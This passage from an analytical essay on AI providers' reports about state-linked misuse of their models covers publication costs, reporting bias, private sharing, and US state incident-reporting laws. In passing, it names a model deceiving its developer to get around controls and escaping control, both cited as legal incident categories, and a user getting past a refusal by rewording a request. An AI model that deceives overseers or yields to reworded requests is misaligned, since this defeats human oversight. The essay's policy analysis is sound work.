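### What publishing costs

A report shows its subjects what gave them away. Egloff and Smeets note that a group that knows somebody is watching may change its methods, go quiet or abandon the operation. They add that an accuser could gain by revealing only the group's methods that it finds hardest to observe, which may push the group towards methods that are easier to watch. This takes careful planning, and it works for an AI provider only if the group keeps using its model.

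Publishing also shows imitators what is possible. Egloff and Smeets mention the argument that Iran expanded its online propaganda partly because Russia's had received so much attention. AI agents that run most of an attack became common in the year after Anthropic described GTG-1002, but that doesn't prove hackers got the idea from the report. Free programs that do the same thing were also spreading, and Anthropic had not published the hackers' exact instructions.

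Some accusations will be wrong. Romanosky (2017) argued in *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Attacks* that a company gains prestige and customers by naming a state but does not suffer the serious consequences if the accusation causes a diplomatic crisis. A hasty accusation can push a government to respond before it is ready, and companies that contradict each other confuse the public.

Blaming a foreign government for a hack can also hurt the victim. Channel Dive, a trade publication, reports that it can trigger the act-of-war exceptions in a company's cyber insurance. Calling an intruder "state-sponsored" without good evidence could therefore cost a hacked company its insurance payout.

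A company that accuses a state may face retaliation, as Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky, warned in *The ethics and perils of APT research* (2016). The accused state may treat the company as an agent of its home country, shut it out of public contracts and scare off its partners. Employees from the accused country may face treason charges, and foreign employees who live there may lose their right to stay. American AI companies that don't sell in China, Russia or Iran have less to lose by accusing those states than by accusing a country where they have customers.

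Guerrero-Saade also called the public version of a security company's report a "PR-coup" that attracts customers for its private reports. He complained that analysts treated hypotheses as facts, and that companies either blamed states with "comical predictability" or refused to blame anyone, even when the proof was overwhelming.

An AI provider has more mixed motives for publishing, because each case also shows the public that criminals and spies found its product useful. But the provider can still benefit politically, as Anthropic did when it used GTG-1002 to argue for controls on chip exports.

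### Whose operations get reported

Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay studied which hacking campaigns security companies choose to report. For *A tale of two cybers* (2021), they collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from companies and 71 from independent research centres. They expected companies to favour campaigns with unusual methods, wealthy victims and well-known attackers, because these make the best advertisements.

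Only 82 of the companies' reports (13%) discussed threats to civil society, which includes activists, journalists and charities, and 22 focused mainly on those threats. Eight reports tracked the use of commercial spyware. By 2018, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had found signs of such spyware in 51 countries.

Companies also blamed different governments than independent researchers did. In cases that affected civil society, the companies attributed 35 campaigns to China, Russia or Iran and only five to other states. The independent centres attributed six to those three countries and 11 to others, including Ethiopia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

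Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that independent researchers are also biased, because they look for attacks on civil society. The comparison therefore can't show the true proportions, but it shows that the companies missed or ignored a class of attacks.

Reports about a hacking group can leave out some of its victims. Of the 57 company reports the researchers found on APT28, the Russian military hackers, only 15 mentioned civil society. Yet the security company SecureWorks found that 36% of the targets in one APT28 phishing campaign were activists, journalists and similar people. A reader of the other 42 reports might have thought that the group attacked only governments, armies and large firms.

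US security companies also avoid openly attributing operations to their own government, according to *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Incidents* (Romanosky and Boudreaux, 2021). Yet the Council on Foreign Relations' list of cyber operations included 22 that the Council thought the US government had at least partly sponsored.

AI companies seem to have some of these biases but not others. Dissidents will never be large customers, but AI companies write a lot about surveillance of them, probably because the companies can see the police doing the work. Anthropic has also accused officials of the United Arab Emirates and described a surveillance system built for Mali. In these respects its coverage is broader than that of the security companies in the study.

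The reports' bias towards certain countries may come from providers' rules as much as from politics. Anyone in China, Russia or Iran who uses Claude has to get around Anthropic's location restrictions, which gives investigators an extra reason to look at the account. An allied police force can buy access legitimately, and if it uses a model to monitor protesters, the provider may see it as an ordinary customer whose contract allows the work. Disruption reports are poor evidence about which governments use AI most for surveillance, because they mainly cover governments whose employees had to break rules to do so.

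### Private sharing

Guerrero-Saade expected mature security companies to stop publishing these reports and deliver them only to partners who need them. This would avoid most of the drawbacks of publishing. But he recognised that sceptical outsiders would then be unable to check the findings, so companies would need another way to have the findings tested. The dispute over GTG-1002 shows why such outsiders are useful, since Klein explained some of the evidence only after they complained.

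Partners can receive sensitive details, such as account records and the wording of prompts, and can search for the same actor before it knows it has been noticed. Everyone who receives this material is also a target for espionage. Guerrero-Saade pointed out that an intelligence agency that broke into one leading security company could use the company's files to watch many other countries' operations. An AI provider's investigation files would be just as attractive to such an agency, particularly if they contained documents from several ministries.

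Sharing with governments raises further problems. The Center on Law and Security (2016), at New York University, noted that companies worry about legal liability, and that the government both works with them and enforces rules against them. CyberSecPolitics (2019), a security blog, quotes an interview-based study that recommended more cooperation but warned that it could backfire if too close or too structured. An American AI company that passes everything to Washington would also find it harder to deny that it acts for the US government.

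### What the law requires

Disruption reports are voluntary, and the two best-known American state laws on advanced AI would not change that for most state-linked misuse. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. It covers four kinds of event:

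- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

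The duty does not depend on whether the user works for a state. GTG-1002 would probably not have triggered it, because people approved the main steps and nobody has reported catastrophic damage. Neither Mali's Lakana 360 platform nor a propaganda campaign would trigger it either. An attack by a state's hackers would do so only if it was catastrophic and the model carried it out largely by itself.

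The public also wouldn't learn about individual cases under SB 53, because it exempts the reports from public records requests and provides only for an anonymised annual summary.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. After amendments it largely follows California's approach, so it too covers catastrophes and lets companies decide whether to report ordinary spying and propaganda.

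If lawmakers require providers to report misuse, it would be better to base the duty on what the user did, such as hacking a government network or compiling files on dissidents. A provider can often establish this from the account alone. If the duty covered only misuse by states, a company could avoid it by not finding out who its users were.

### What a useful report would state

Romanosky described proposals for an independent international body that would standardise the names of hacking groups, publish indicators of compromise and use uniform confidence levels. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* recommends that governments practise "reasonable transparency", explaining the reasons for an accusation while holding back what has to stay secret. AI companies can follow this advice without a new institution, because they or others have already published most of what a useful report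 would contain.

| What the report should state | Published example |
|---|---|
| A separate confidence level for each claim | Anthropic had high confidence that GTG-14022 was one actor and medium confidence that it was a contractor |
| The evidence for a state link, and the best rival explanation | Mandiant described what else would have to be true if it was wrong about APT1 |
| Something that outsiders can check | OpenAI named the hashtag from the campaign against Takaichi and the sites where it found it |
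| How the user got past the model's safeguards | Anthropic reported that Claude refused a police academy student's first request and accepted a reworded one |
| What the actor did after the ban | OpenAI reported the return of Stop News, and Meta published repeated updates on Doppelganger |
| How the company chose its cases | Guru and colleagues explained why they picked the 832 accounts |

Most reports still omit the total number of accounts that the company banned for each kind of misuse, including how many it believed were state-linked. This figure would show whether ten published cases came from 20 banned accounts or 2,000, although it wouldn't show how many accounts the company had missed.

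If reports also included how long each account was active before the ban, outsiders could estimate how much a ban disrupts the user's work and whether a provider is banning accounts sooner than it used to. A company may prefer not to reveal that it took months to notice a spy, but it can't easily justify withholding this as a way to protect its methods, because the banned user already knows when the account was first used and when it was banned.
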